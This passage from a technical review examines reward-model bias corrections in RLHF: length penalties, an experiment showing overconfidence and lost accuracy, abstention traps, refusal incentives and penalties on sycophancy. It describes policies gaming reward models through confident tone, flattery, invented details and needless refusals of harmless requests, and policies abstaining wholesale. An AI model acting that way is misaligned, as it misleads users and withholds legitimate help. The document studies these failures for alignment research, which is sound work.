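A length correction may remove useful detail, and it may also make answers more assertive if the reward model favours a confident tone. Once longer answers stop earning reward, training favours whatever else raises the score. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, where suppressing one habit leads the policy to exploit another that the reward also favours. The idea is plausible wherever a reward model has several biases, but there is little direct evidence for it. None of the 30 corrections in their survey was reported with a measurement of how confident the trained policy's answers sounded, so they ran their own experiment.

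### Twelve training runs

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of requests to chat assistants. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four answers per prompt, β = 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

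The researchers then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from each of two sets, MMLU and TriviaQA. MMLU is multiple-choice, and the model replies with a single letter. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, which the model had to answer in its own words, along with the probability that its answer was right. A Claude model judged whether each answer matched the reference. To test for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy, the researchers challenged the model's answers and counted how many correct ones it replaced with wrong ones.

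The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where they matter most.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
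| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Right answers ranked above wrong ones | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The row below calibration error gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

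The stronger penalty shortened the average answer by 34 tokens and left MMLU scores unchanged, and many evaluations would have checked only those two measures. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 4. At λ = 4, the measures of overconfidence moved in the same direction, but four runs were too few to separate the changes from chance. Sycophancy showed no consistent trend. Preference training without a penalty left the TriviaQA results unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage, rather than preference training in general.

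Most of the growth in overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 0.24 at λ = 0 and by 0.43 at λ = 8. The fall in accuracy contributed 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and the rise in confidence only 0.04. A well-calibrated model would have become less confident as it got more answers wrong, so "overconfident" is a fair description of the result. But the idea that the policy trades length for a bolder tone fits the small rise in confidence better than the larger fall in accuracy. Rescaling the stated probabilities would not fix the problem, because confidence had also become a less reliable guide to which answers were right.

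### From length to confidence

Lamparth and colleagues propose that a length penalty removes hedges because models tend to add qualifications and elaboration when they are unsure. They add that reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to restore the hedges.

The first step rests on *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), which calls this behaviour verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk at length when they don't know the answer. The researchers split models' answers by length and compared the models' uncertainty in the two groups. For open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to its own words. For closed models they used a score based on how much the answers to a question vary in meaning. The verbose answers showed higher uncertainty and were less accurate. To save money, the paper proposes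 asking the weakest model first and passing the question to a stronger one only if the answer is verbose.

However, that comparison is between answers to different questions, and hard questions may get both longer and worse answers. GRPO compares answers to the same question, where the longest of four attempts need not be the least certain. A length penalty would remove doubt in particular only if length and uncertainty were linked within prompts, as in the earlier example in which hedges and length rose together. The evidence for the second step is stronger, since Fein and colleagues and Leng and colleagues both found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording.

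The route explains why confidence rose but not why right answers became wrong, because deleting "I think" from a correct answer leaves it correct. Perhaps the policy stopped writing the sentence of context that would have led it to the right name, or perhaps it learned to give the first answer that came up. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that the model still had the knowledge, at least when the question listed the options.

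### Other ways to read the result

The researchers did not count refusals or abstentions, and a reply such as "I don't know" would be marked wrong on TriviaQA. They think an increase in such replies is unlikely, partly because the judge compares answers with a reference and partly because the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on how the model scales its confidence. Neither reason rules out an increase. The model's average confidence of 84% is better evidence against one, since a model that had begun to decline questions would be unlikely to give such high confidence.

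They also did not check whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the change. They suggest testing this by comparing answers to the same prompt to see whether the reward rises with stated confidence when length is held constant. An independent audit they cite of the same reward model points to other possible causes. The audit, which did not cover confidence, tested 17 features of answers and found 10 that the reward model favoured and a strong AI judge disfavoured, including invented supporting details and made-up quotations from named officials.

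The penalty was very strong for such a small β. Suppose that answers to one prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 40 tokens, and that GRPO's division by the spread of rewards raises the effective β from 0.02 to 0.1. In the Gaussian example, a net penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would then shorten the average answer by 1,280 tokens. Even if half the penalty only cancelled a learned preference for length, the reduction would be 640 tokens, about three times the length of the answers. The real runs shortened them by 34 tokens, so they measured the policy early in its move towards an extreme optimum. A milder penalty, with an optimum that training can reach, might have quite different side effects.

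The unpenalised runs may also have stayed closer to the starting model. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help, as would a run with an equally large penalty on some harmless feature. Without one of these, we can't rule out that any strong extra pressure would have damaged a small model's free-form answers.

The test was also narrow. It used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single AI judge graded all the TriviaQA answers. Answers averaged about 200 tokens, so the 256-token limit must have cut some off during training and left little room for real verbosity. The interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

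### Signs of substitution elsewhere

The same pattern appears in related work, though less clearly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which suppressing one known shortcut made the models rely more on another. They also cite an experiment that used PPO with separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving more weight to relevance shortened the answers, while the factuality and completeness scores fell. The experimenters attributed this to competing goals, which explains the result equally well, and they measured the shift with the same rewards used in training.

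A length penalty might also make models more sycophantic, because disagreeing politely takes more words. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. However, when the researchers separately asked the models for a one-word verdict, siding with the user was not reliably linked to the length of the full reply.

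The GRPO experiment measured whether a model gives up a correct fact when challenged, not this form of sycophancy. The model already did so 65% of the time before training, which left limited room for an increase. They also cite work that found a link in the opposite direction: a policy trained to exploit a reward model's sycophancy also became more verbose. If that holds more widely, penalising length could just as well reduce flattery.

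### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues sort results like these by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any bias that the correction did not target also shifted.

| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
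| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one, because the gain from removing the first bias hides the harm from the second. Oddly, the scheme counts a shift in either direction, so a length penalty that improved answers and also reduced flattery would be a contaminated success.

They class the GRPO result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution because TriviaQA accuracy, which they take as true quality, fell while confidence rose by 4 points. With MMLU as the measure of true quality, the result would be neutral substitution. The same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection if confidence had not risen. A developer would want to avoid all of these results, but the remedies differ. Overcorrection may call for a weaker penalty if the problem is the penalty's strength rather than its target,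 while substitution calls for attention to the second bias.

The class of outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. A length correction fitted to human preferences may lead the same policy to a different outcome than one fitted to an AI judge's preferences, because length correlates with different things in the two datasets.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a stored set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the outcome depends on the reference policy, which the test does not use.

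In a small example that follows their construction, the correction removes a preference of 1 point per standard deviation of length, with β = 1 and every feature measured in standard deviations. In the linear-Gaussian setting, each feature then shifts by the negative of its covariance with length under the reference policy. Four developers apply the same corrected reward model to four different reference policies.

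| Reference policy | Confidence, covariance with length | Quality, covariance with length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Answers get shorter by the same amount in all four cases. Policy A's long answers are mostly padding, so it improves. Policy C's long answers qualify their claims and are more often correct, so it becomes worse and more confident. The reward model and the stored responses are the same in every case, so any score calculated from them is also the same, even if the test set is expanded with more questions or features.

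The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also lets the reference policy vary while the test responses stay fixed. A developer who draws the test responses from the reference policy could estimate the covariances in the table and, in this simple setting, predict the outcome. Real policies move further from the reference policy than in this setting, and the responses they end up writing may be rare or absent in the sample.

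A fixed benchmark can still help to pick a promising reward model, but it can't prove that a correction removed a bias. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study that trained policies on ten reward models of graded quality and used other reward models as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 with Best-of-N and 0.61 with PPO.

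Their second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that a developer can determine the outcome directly by comparing what the two trained policies write and measuring both true quality and every other bias of interest. These measurements are difficult because true quality is what the reward model was meant to approximate, and a bias that nobody thought to measure stays hidden.

By that standard, five of the 30 surveyed corrections lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved it, but their studies tracked too few other habits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen had no usable measure of their own effect on quality. The five include Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO, whose win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to about 45% at one setting of β. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is significant, although Park and colleagues did not.

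### Refusals under a length penalty

A length penalty can encourage refusals because they are usually short. Suppose a full answer takes 300 tokens and a refusal takes 50, and the length penalty, net of any learned preference for length, is 0.5 points per 100 tokens. The penalty then favours the refusal by 1.25 points. If the reference policy refuses 2% of the time and the reward is otherwise equal, the optimal policy refuses 6.6% of the time at β = 1 and 20% at β = 0.5. A reward model would prevent this if it reliably identified needless refusals and scored them low enough.

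In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO, with and without the length penalty from Singhal and colleagues. They had GPT-4 compare the answers with those from before PPO. Answers from the runs without the penalty got much worse late in training. The penalised runs were steadier but also declined towards the end, which Miao and colleagues attribute to habits that a length penalty doesn't address, such as excessive caution.

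Lamparth and colleagues give the example of a question about why serial killers got away with murder for so long in the 1970s and 1980s. The models trained with and without the length penalty both refused to answer. The one trained without it urged the user to seek professional help and disconnect from the internet. The penalty made the refusal shorter. Lamparth and colleagues count this as pressure moving to a habit the penalty didn't target, but the example fits a simpler explanation, that PPO had already taught the model to refuse and the penalty didn't change that.

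Indirect comparisons suggest the same thing. Miao and colleagues' method, which penalises a change in the model's internal activations instead of any visible feature, beat plain PPO on 78% of Anthropic's harmlessness prompts but beat PPO with the length penalty on only 52%. The length-penalised model was therefore apparently stronger than plain PPO on prompts where caution matters most. However, GPT-4, the judge, may just have scored plain PPO's long, moralising answers lower, and nobody counted refusals in either model.

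The caution more likely came from harmlessness training. The reward model was trained on comparisons that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, which cover both helpful and harmless behaviour. When a request is dangerous, the refusal should rank higher. A reward model fitted to many such pairs can learn to favour the wording of a refusal, and then reward that wording even in response to an innocent question that mentions murder.

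There is better evidence that correcting a reward model's length bias can affect refusals, though it covers only the reward model itself. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted a reward model's training pairs to improve its score on a benchmark for reliance on length and formatting. The reward model's accuracy then fell by 44 percentage points on the easiest group of harmless requests that a model should answer. The method had given less weight to pairs in which a long, compliant answer beat a short refusal. Those pairs look like length bias, but they also teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals.

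CROME is the only surveyed correction with a reported measure of refusals in selected answers. It trains a reward model on extra pairs designed to isolate what makes an answer good. Under Best-of-N, it raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. This increase is small, and CROME is not a length penalty. No study surveyed here shows that a length penalty made a trained policy refuse more often.

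### When wrong answers cost points

For penalties on wrong answers, the evidence of evasion is much stronger. These rewards have no length term. A common version gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, as in the earlier payoff example. Without the option of hedging, the model should abstain whenever its probability p of being right is below 0.5, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. More generally, if a wrong answer costs b points and abstaining earns a, abstaining is best when

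p < (a + b)/(1 + b).

With b = 1, raising a from 0 to 0.3 moves the threshold from 50% to 65%, and lowering a to −0.5 moves it to 25%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models react to different rewards for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of −0.5, a Granite model with 2 billion parameters never abstained and got 49.1% of the questions right. At −0.25 it abstained on 7%, and at +0.3 it abstained on every question, which made it useless. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters abstained on only 41% at +0.3. Its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and its share of right answers fell from at most 67.5% to about 49%. In every hundred questions, it therefore gave 22 fewer wrong answers and at most 19 fewer right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much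 harm a wrong medical answer does.

On open-ended questions, the same training did not reduce false answers. The starting model said "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

### How abstaining takes over

A sensible threshold does not seem to fully explain the Granite result, since a model that gets half the questions right is presumably sure of some of them. *KARL* (2026) traces the problem to early training, when many groups of sampled answers contain no correct one. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always earns the higher reward.

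GRPO then magnifies abstention's lead over wrong answers. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain. After normalisation, the abstentions have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. As long as a wrong answer earns less than abstaining, these numbers are the same whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9. Dividing by the spread cancels the size of the gap, just as it cancelled the size of a length penalty, so the size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer.

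Preferring abstention is right for questions the model can't answer. But one policy learns from all the questions, so it can learn to abstain in general before it has found the answers it could have given. Once every response in a group abstains, the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the policy gets no signal to stop abstaining. *KARL* calls this an abstention trap. Rewarding only correct answers avoids the trap and improves accuracy, but the model then never abstains, and it states many falsehoods.

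According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the pull of the KL term towards the reference policy can vanish as well. The paper presents this as a caveat to proposals that tests and rewards should penalise errors more than abstentions. Such a reward may have a reasonable optimum that training never reaches. However, collapse isn't inevitable, and the paper acknowledges reported successes with the same three-level reward.

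*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a more selective outcome. The researchers designed its two-valued reward to favour expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It abstained mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The researchers attribute this to the pressure to change the model as little as possible, since keeping a confident correct answer requires no change. Even so, a user who would have welcomed a good guess gets none on more than half of the PopQA questions.

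### Paying for honest confidence

Several remedies make the reward depend on what the model knows. *KARL* adjusts it to an estimate of the model's knowledge boundary. *TIAR* varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, from +1 when every attempt fails, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed. If the reward falls in a straight line between those points, it equals 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Abstaining still beats an attempt only when p is below 0.5, but the incentive doubles. On a question the model gets right 90% of the time, abstaining now earns 1.6 points less than answering on average, instead of 0.8 less.

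Another approach, a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues, removes abstention as a separate choice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* names it as the closest method to its own repair. The model always answers and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier score, which is the squared difference between c and that 1 or 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p².

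| Chance of being right | +1 or −1 for an attempt | With Brier score, honest confidence | With Brier score, always claims 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.60 | +0.04 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| 0.8 | +0.60 | +0.64 | +0.63 |

An honest attempt never has a negative value, so the model gains nothing by staying silent, and a bluff on a hard question loses almost half a point. The reward therefore discourages both overconfidence and evasion, at least on questions whose answers a program or judge can check.

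The paper finds that correctness must carry more weight in the reward than the confidence score. If the Brier score counts double, an answer with a 20% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 20% has an expected reward of 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero has a reward of 0, so the policy would get a higher reward for nonsense than for an honest attempt.

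## Choosing and checking the strength of the correction

Developers set the strength of a correction by methods ranging from guessing a constant to deriving one from a formula. Each method controls one quantity, such as the penalty per token, the average length or the correlation between reward and length, but everything else can still change.

### Constants and sweeps

Many penalties start as a guess. Zhang and colleagues advise keeping the length penalty small so that it doesn't disturb the rest of the reward too much, but they compared their coefficient of 0.1 only with 0. A coefficient of 0.05 might have worked just as well, and 0.2 might have saved more tokens without hurting performance.

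Borrowing a constant from another project is riskier. Huang and colleagues took their fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character from earlier work, and its effect depended on the data as well as on each reward model's scale. With this penalty, a 600-character difference in length between two answers shifts their relative scores by 0.6 points. The length difference is under 600 characters for 60% of pairs on RewardBench, compared with under 40% on AlpacaEval, so the penalty had more influence on AlpacaEval. It changed nothing for most reward models derived from DPO, whose implicit scores are large.

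In a sweep, you try several strengths and keep the best. The spelling-test experiment gave correct answers a reward of 1 − α · σ(z), with α = 0.4. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* used the same reward for correct answers and swept α up to 1.0. At α = 1, a correct answer of average length earns 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.27. A wrong answer earns 0, so a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one, even at the strongest setting.

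The developer still has to choose a penalty strength, and win rate is a poor guide. Suppose a penalty changes 28 answers out of 100, making 20 more concise and 8 wrong. The judge prefers the 20 concise answers and also 4 of the wrong ones, because they read well. Counting ties as half, the new policy's win rate is 60%, despite the 8 new errors. The highest win rate in a sweep is also likely to be inflated by chance. If five strengths are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest measured rate will exceed its true value by 1.2 points on average.

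### Aiming for zero correlation

A developer can instead choose the strength at which reward no longer correlates with length. Huang and colleagues' calibration does this by subtracting from each score the typical score for a response of that length, estimated with a fitted curve. The more biased a reward model was, the more of its preferences the calibration reversed (a rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.50 for the fixed penalty). As the researchers raised the share of the data used in each local fit from 10% to 100%, the average gain on RewardBench stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points, while the worst loss for any reward model shrank from 2.5 points to 1.0.

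The calibration constant, c, controls how much of the curve to subtract. A value of 1 subtracts the whole trend and is meant to make the reward neutral. A higher value subtracts more than the trend, which creates a counter-bias.

Choosing c by benchmark accuracy can favour a counter-bias for the wrong reason. If the preferred answers in a benchmark happen to be shorter than the rejected ones, a reward model gains accuracy by penalising length, even if users asking other questions would want the longer answers.

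Removing the whole trend can also remove real information. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems using PPO. They then froze its value function, or critic, which had learned to predict whether an answer would be correct, and used its prediction as the reward for further training. The critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Accuracy fell almost as steeply, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the trend was legitimate. But the score also fell with length among answers to the same problem with the same outcome (a correlation of −0.43), so this critic was biased towards short answers, unlike most reward models in this literature.

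To remove only the bias, Li and colleagues measured how the score changed with length separately for correct and incorrect answers, then subtracted the average of the two trends. Averaged across the two groups, short and long answers with the same outcome then scored alike, but the score still tended to fall with length among correct answers (a correlation of −0.26) and rise with length among incorrect ones (+0.22).

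The fitted strength didn't stay neutral under a different length limit either. When the researchers lowered the limit from 5,120 tokens to 4,096 and refitted the correction, a gap of 0.049 remained between short and long answers with the same outcome. Multiplying the correction by 1.3 reduced the gap to 0.028, multiplying it by 1.7 eliminated it, and multiplying it by 2 reversed it to −0.021. Checking several multiples this way requires only stored answers with known outcomes and no training.

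### Length and accuracy at four strengths

Li and colleagues also trained policies with four strengths of correction. They measured strength as the spread of the correction within a group of eight answers, divided by the average difference in score between correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns give accuracy on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2% and ordinary PPO with an answer key peaked at 25.0%.

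| Strength | Training steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the policy exploited the reward's preference for short answers. As the strength increased, answers went from shorter than the original policy's to longer. Linear interpolation between the middle two runs suggests that length would stay the same at a strength of about 20%. The full correction, which was meant to be neutral, had a strength of 56% and made answers a third longer. One likely reason is that these runs used no KL penalty to keep the policy near its original length, so even a small remaining length preference in the reward could have a large effect.

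The best strength depends on when the developer measures accuracy. The full correction had the highest peak and the lowest final score, while the 16% correction had the best final score. Each strength had only one run, the runs differed in duration, and the exam has 30 problems, so small differences mean little. Picking the best of many noisy evaluations inflates the peak, so Li and colleagues subtracted the gain expected from chance alone. This lowered the peak from 29.2% to 25.7%, still above the 21.4% to 22.7% they calculated the same way for their final method.

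Length alone didn't explain the decline. In the run with the full correction, the number of times the model stated its answer per response rose from 1.8 to 68, and the share of responses with unfinished reasoning rose from 25% to 91%. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated more strongly with these restatements (−0.87) than with length (−0.51). A developer tracking only length and accuracy would have seen accuracy fall but missed the repetition.

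Changing the form of the reward worked better than any of the four strengths. The final method gives a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising the score further earns nothing more. Its correction has a strength of 91% on the same scale, yet average length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. The correction was still necessary, because with a threshold alone, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

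### Setting a length instead of a penalty

*LACONIC* (2026) and *Leash* (2025) ask the developer for a target length and adjust the penalty during training. *LACONIC* maximises the average reward while keeping the average length within a budget of B tokens. Its method, Lagrangian optimisation, turns the limit into a price λ and works with the expression

average reward − λ · (average length/B − 1).

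Training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to raise this expression at the current λ. The other raises λ if the average length is over the budget and lowers it if the average is under. In its simplest form, with a step size η, the second update is

new λ = max(0, old λ + η · (average length/B − 1)).

In the Gaussian example, unpenalised answers average 332 tokens. If the policy reaches its optimum after each update, then with a budget of 280 tokens and η = 5, the first three updates raise the penalty to 0.33, 0.53 and 0.64 points per 100 tokens, and the average length falls to 311, 298 and 291 tokens. The penalty eventually settles at 0.81, the value given by the earlier formula. At β = 0.5 it would settle at 0.66. The developer doesn't need to know β, the scale of the reward or the size of its learned preference for length, because the measured length reflects all of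 them.

The developer still needs a good target. *LACONIC* bases the budget on practical limits such as response time and computing resources, which don't measure how much of the text is padding. The update also doesn't account for how the policy meets the budget. If full answers take 300 tokens and refusals take 50, a policy can meet an average budget of 280 by refusing 8% of requests, and λ then stops rising.

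*LACONIC* limits the average response length, rather than the length of each response, because an olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic. A single per-token penalty can divide the tokens sensibly between the two, since a longer answer is worthwhile only where it earns more reward than the penalty on its extra tokens. But if the reward checks only the final answer, it gives no credit for an explanation, so the policy will cut explanations first, however much users value them.

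*Leash* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a target of 4,000 tokens and compared two variants of its method. One variant shortened responses faster and further than the other, but their accuracy stayed similar, which the paper takes as a sign that the shortening did no harm. A comparison with an unpenalised run would be better evidence, because both variants shorten responses.

A developer can also adjust the length penalty to meet an accuracy target and let length vary, instead of setting a length target and accepting the resulting accuracy. Chang and colleagues describe A-DLP, the adaptive penalty from *Thinking Fast and Right*, as setting its coefficient from the difference in accuracy between the policy and a reference model. This method protects accuracy only on the kinds of question used to measure it.

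### Why one λ does not fit every prompt

In the Gaussian example, a penalty shortens answers in proportion to the variance of their length, so it has a much larger effect on prompts whose answers vary widely in length. Suppose the reward doesn't otherwise depend on length, λ is 0.81 points per 100 tokens and β = 1. The penalty then shortens the average answer by 0.0081 · s² tokens, where s is the standard deviation of length among answers to that prompt. The table compares this penalty with one of 0.65 points per standard deviation, which has the same effect when s is 80.

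| Standard deviation of length | Cut with 0.81 points per 100 tokens | Cut with 0.65 points per standard deviation | λ needed to cut 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 7 | 19 | 5.6 |
| 80 tokens | 52 | 52 | 0.78 |
| 150 tokens | 182 | 97 | 0.22 |

The same λ shortens answers 25 times as much when their lengths have a spread of 150 tokens as when the spread is 30. A developer who tunes λ on short factual questions, where answers vary little in length, could therefore choose a value that removes most of the content from open-ended answers.

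The reward in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* measures length in each prompt's own standard deviations, which reduces the ratio from 25 to 5. In this example, the average answer to every prompt then shortens by about 0.65 of that prompt's standard deviation. This is fairer if the variation in length is mostly padding, but if longer answers contain more, the prompts with the most variation still lose the most content.

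Other methods adjust the strength to difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only responses that come close to the maximum length, with a penalty that grows linearly across a final stretch of tokens. For a correct response, it multiplies the penalty by

(solve rate)^γ,

where the solve rate is the share of the policy's attempts at the problem that succeed. With γ = 1, a correct response to a problem solved 80% of the time pays 80% of the standard penalty, and one to a problem solved 20% of the time pays 20%. With γ = 2, those shares become 64% and 4%. Incorrect responses pay a fixed share, and any response cut off at the limit pays in full, so the policy can't escape the penalty by running on until it has used up its tokens.

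This rule is partly self-correcting. If the penalty makes the policy fail a problem more often, the solve rate falls and the penalty weakens. But the solve rate is only a rough guide to how long an answer should be, because an obscure factual question may be hard but need only one line, and a routine proof may be easy but need a page.

ShorterBetter, another method that Chang and colleagues describe, uses the shortest correct response in the group to set a target length for each problem. The target adapts to what the policy can already do, but if that response is a lucky guess, the target can be too short for sound reasoning. The gated penalties and question-dependent length rewards described earlier also vary the correction's strength by prompt. They have a similar weakness because they use a measured signal, such as accuracy or raters' choices, as a proxy for how much text the reader needs.

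### A penalty derived from a limit on sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the strength of a penalty from the goal that the trained policy should agree with a user's expressed false belief no more often than the reference policy does. They look for the policy that, among those meeting this limit, is closest in KL divergence to the one that training with the uncorrected reward would produce.

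Their solution subtracts a penalty λ from every response that agrees with the false belief. With β as the KL coefficient, the smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

λ* = max(0, β · log(M₁/M₀)),

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses and M₀ is the same average over its other responses. The formula follows from the exact solution. Training with the uncorrected reward multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀. Subtracting λ from the agreeing responses multiplies those odds by exp(−λ/β). The two factors cancel when λ = β · log(M₁/M₀). If M₁ is smaller than M₀, training already reduces agreement and needs no penalty.

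If the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.5 points higher than every correction, λ* is 0.5. Suppose instead that half the agreeing responses score 0 and half score 2, while every correction scores 1. The averages are equal, so comparing them would show no bias, but training favours the agreeing responses that score 2. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees 40% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. The formula gives a penalty of 0.43 points at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. A developer who lowers β therefore has to recalculate the penalty, even if the reward model hasn't changed.

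The penalty is minimal because it changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting. It leaves the relative odds within each kind of response unchanged, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a confused one. The penalty is also neutral, because it stops training from increasing sycophancy but does not remove the sycophancy already in the reference policy.

To see how often such a penalty would be needed, Shapira and colleagues added a false belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, Best-of-N picked agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the others. This test needs no training, and the researchers had measured the scores on responses from a different model, so a developer could use it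 to predict the direction of a bias before starting a full training run.

The penalty is untested. It requires a program that detects whether a prompt contains a false belief and whether a response endorses it. If the program classifies a true belief as false, the penalty trains the policy to contradict users who are right. Agreement can also be implicit, which makes it harder to detect, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the program's errors.

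Estimating the penalty is difficult too. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 point higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much in the average of exp(r/β), so one unusual response among 64 can determine the estimate.

Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the results may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps the average rate of agreement at or below the reference policy's. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under Best-of-N. The single λ works like the penalty weight in *LACONIC*, but it limits agreement instead of length. In the Gaussian example, applying the same method to length, with the reference policy's 300 tokens as the limit, would give the neutral penalty of 0.5 points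 per 100 tokens.

### Testing partial strengths

When a correction makes answers worse, it may be too strong, or it may target something that readers need. A developer can often tell which by training with the correction at fractions of its full strength. If any fraction improves true quality compared with no correction, the full correction was too strong, and otherwise it had the wrong target.

The next table compares two cases in which a penalty of 1.5 points per 100 tokens shortens answers from 332 tokens to 236, as in the earlier Gaussian example. In the first, the ideal length is 300 tokens and quality declines with the square of the distance from it. In the second, every token the penalty removes is useful. The last two columns give the loss of quality on an invented scale.

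| Share of the penalty | Average length | Loss if the penalty is too strong | Loss if the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 332 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 308 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 284 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 260 | 1.56 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 236 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The two cases look identical when the penalty is at full strength, but at a quarter of that strength, one has almost reached the ideal and the other is already worse than with no penalty.

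Making CoLD's length penalty too strong reduced accuracy, which fell sharply only at a hundred times the chosen value. The differences at lower settings are too small to prove that the penalty helped.

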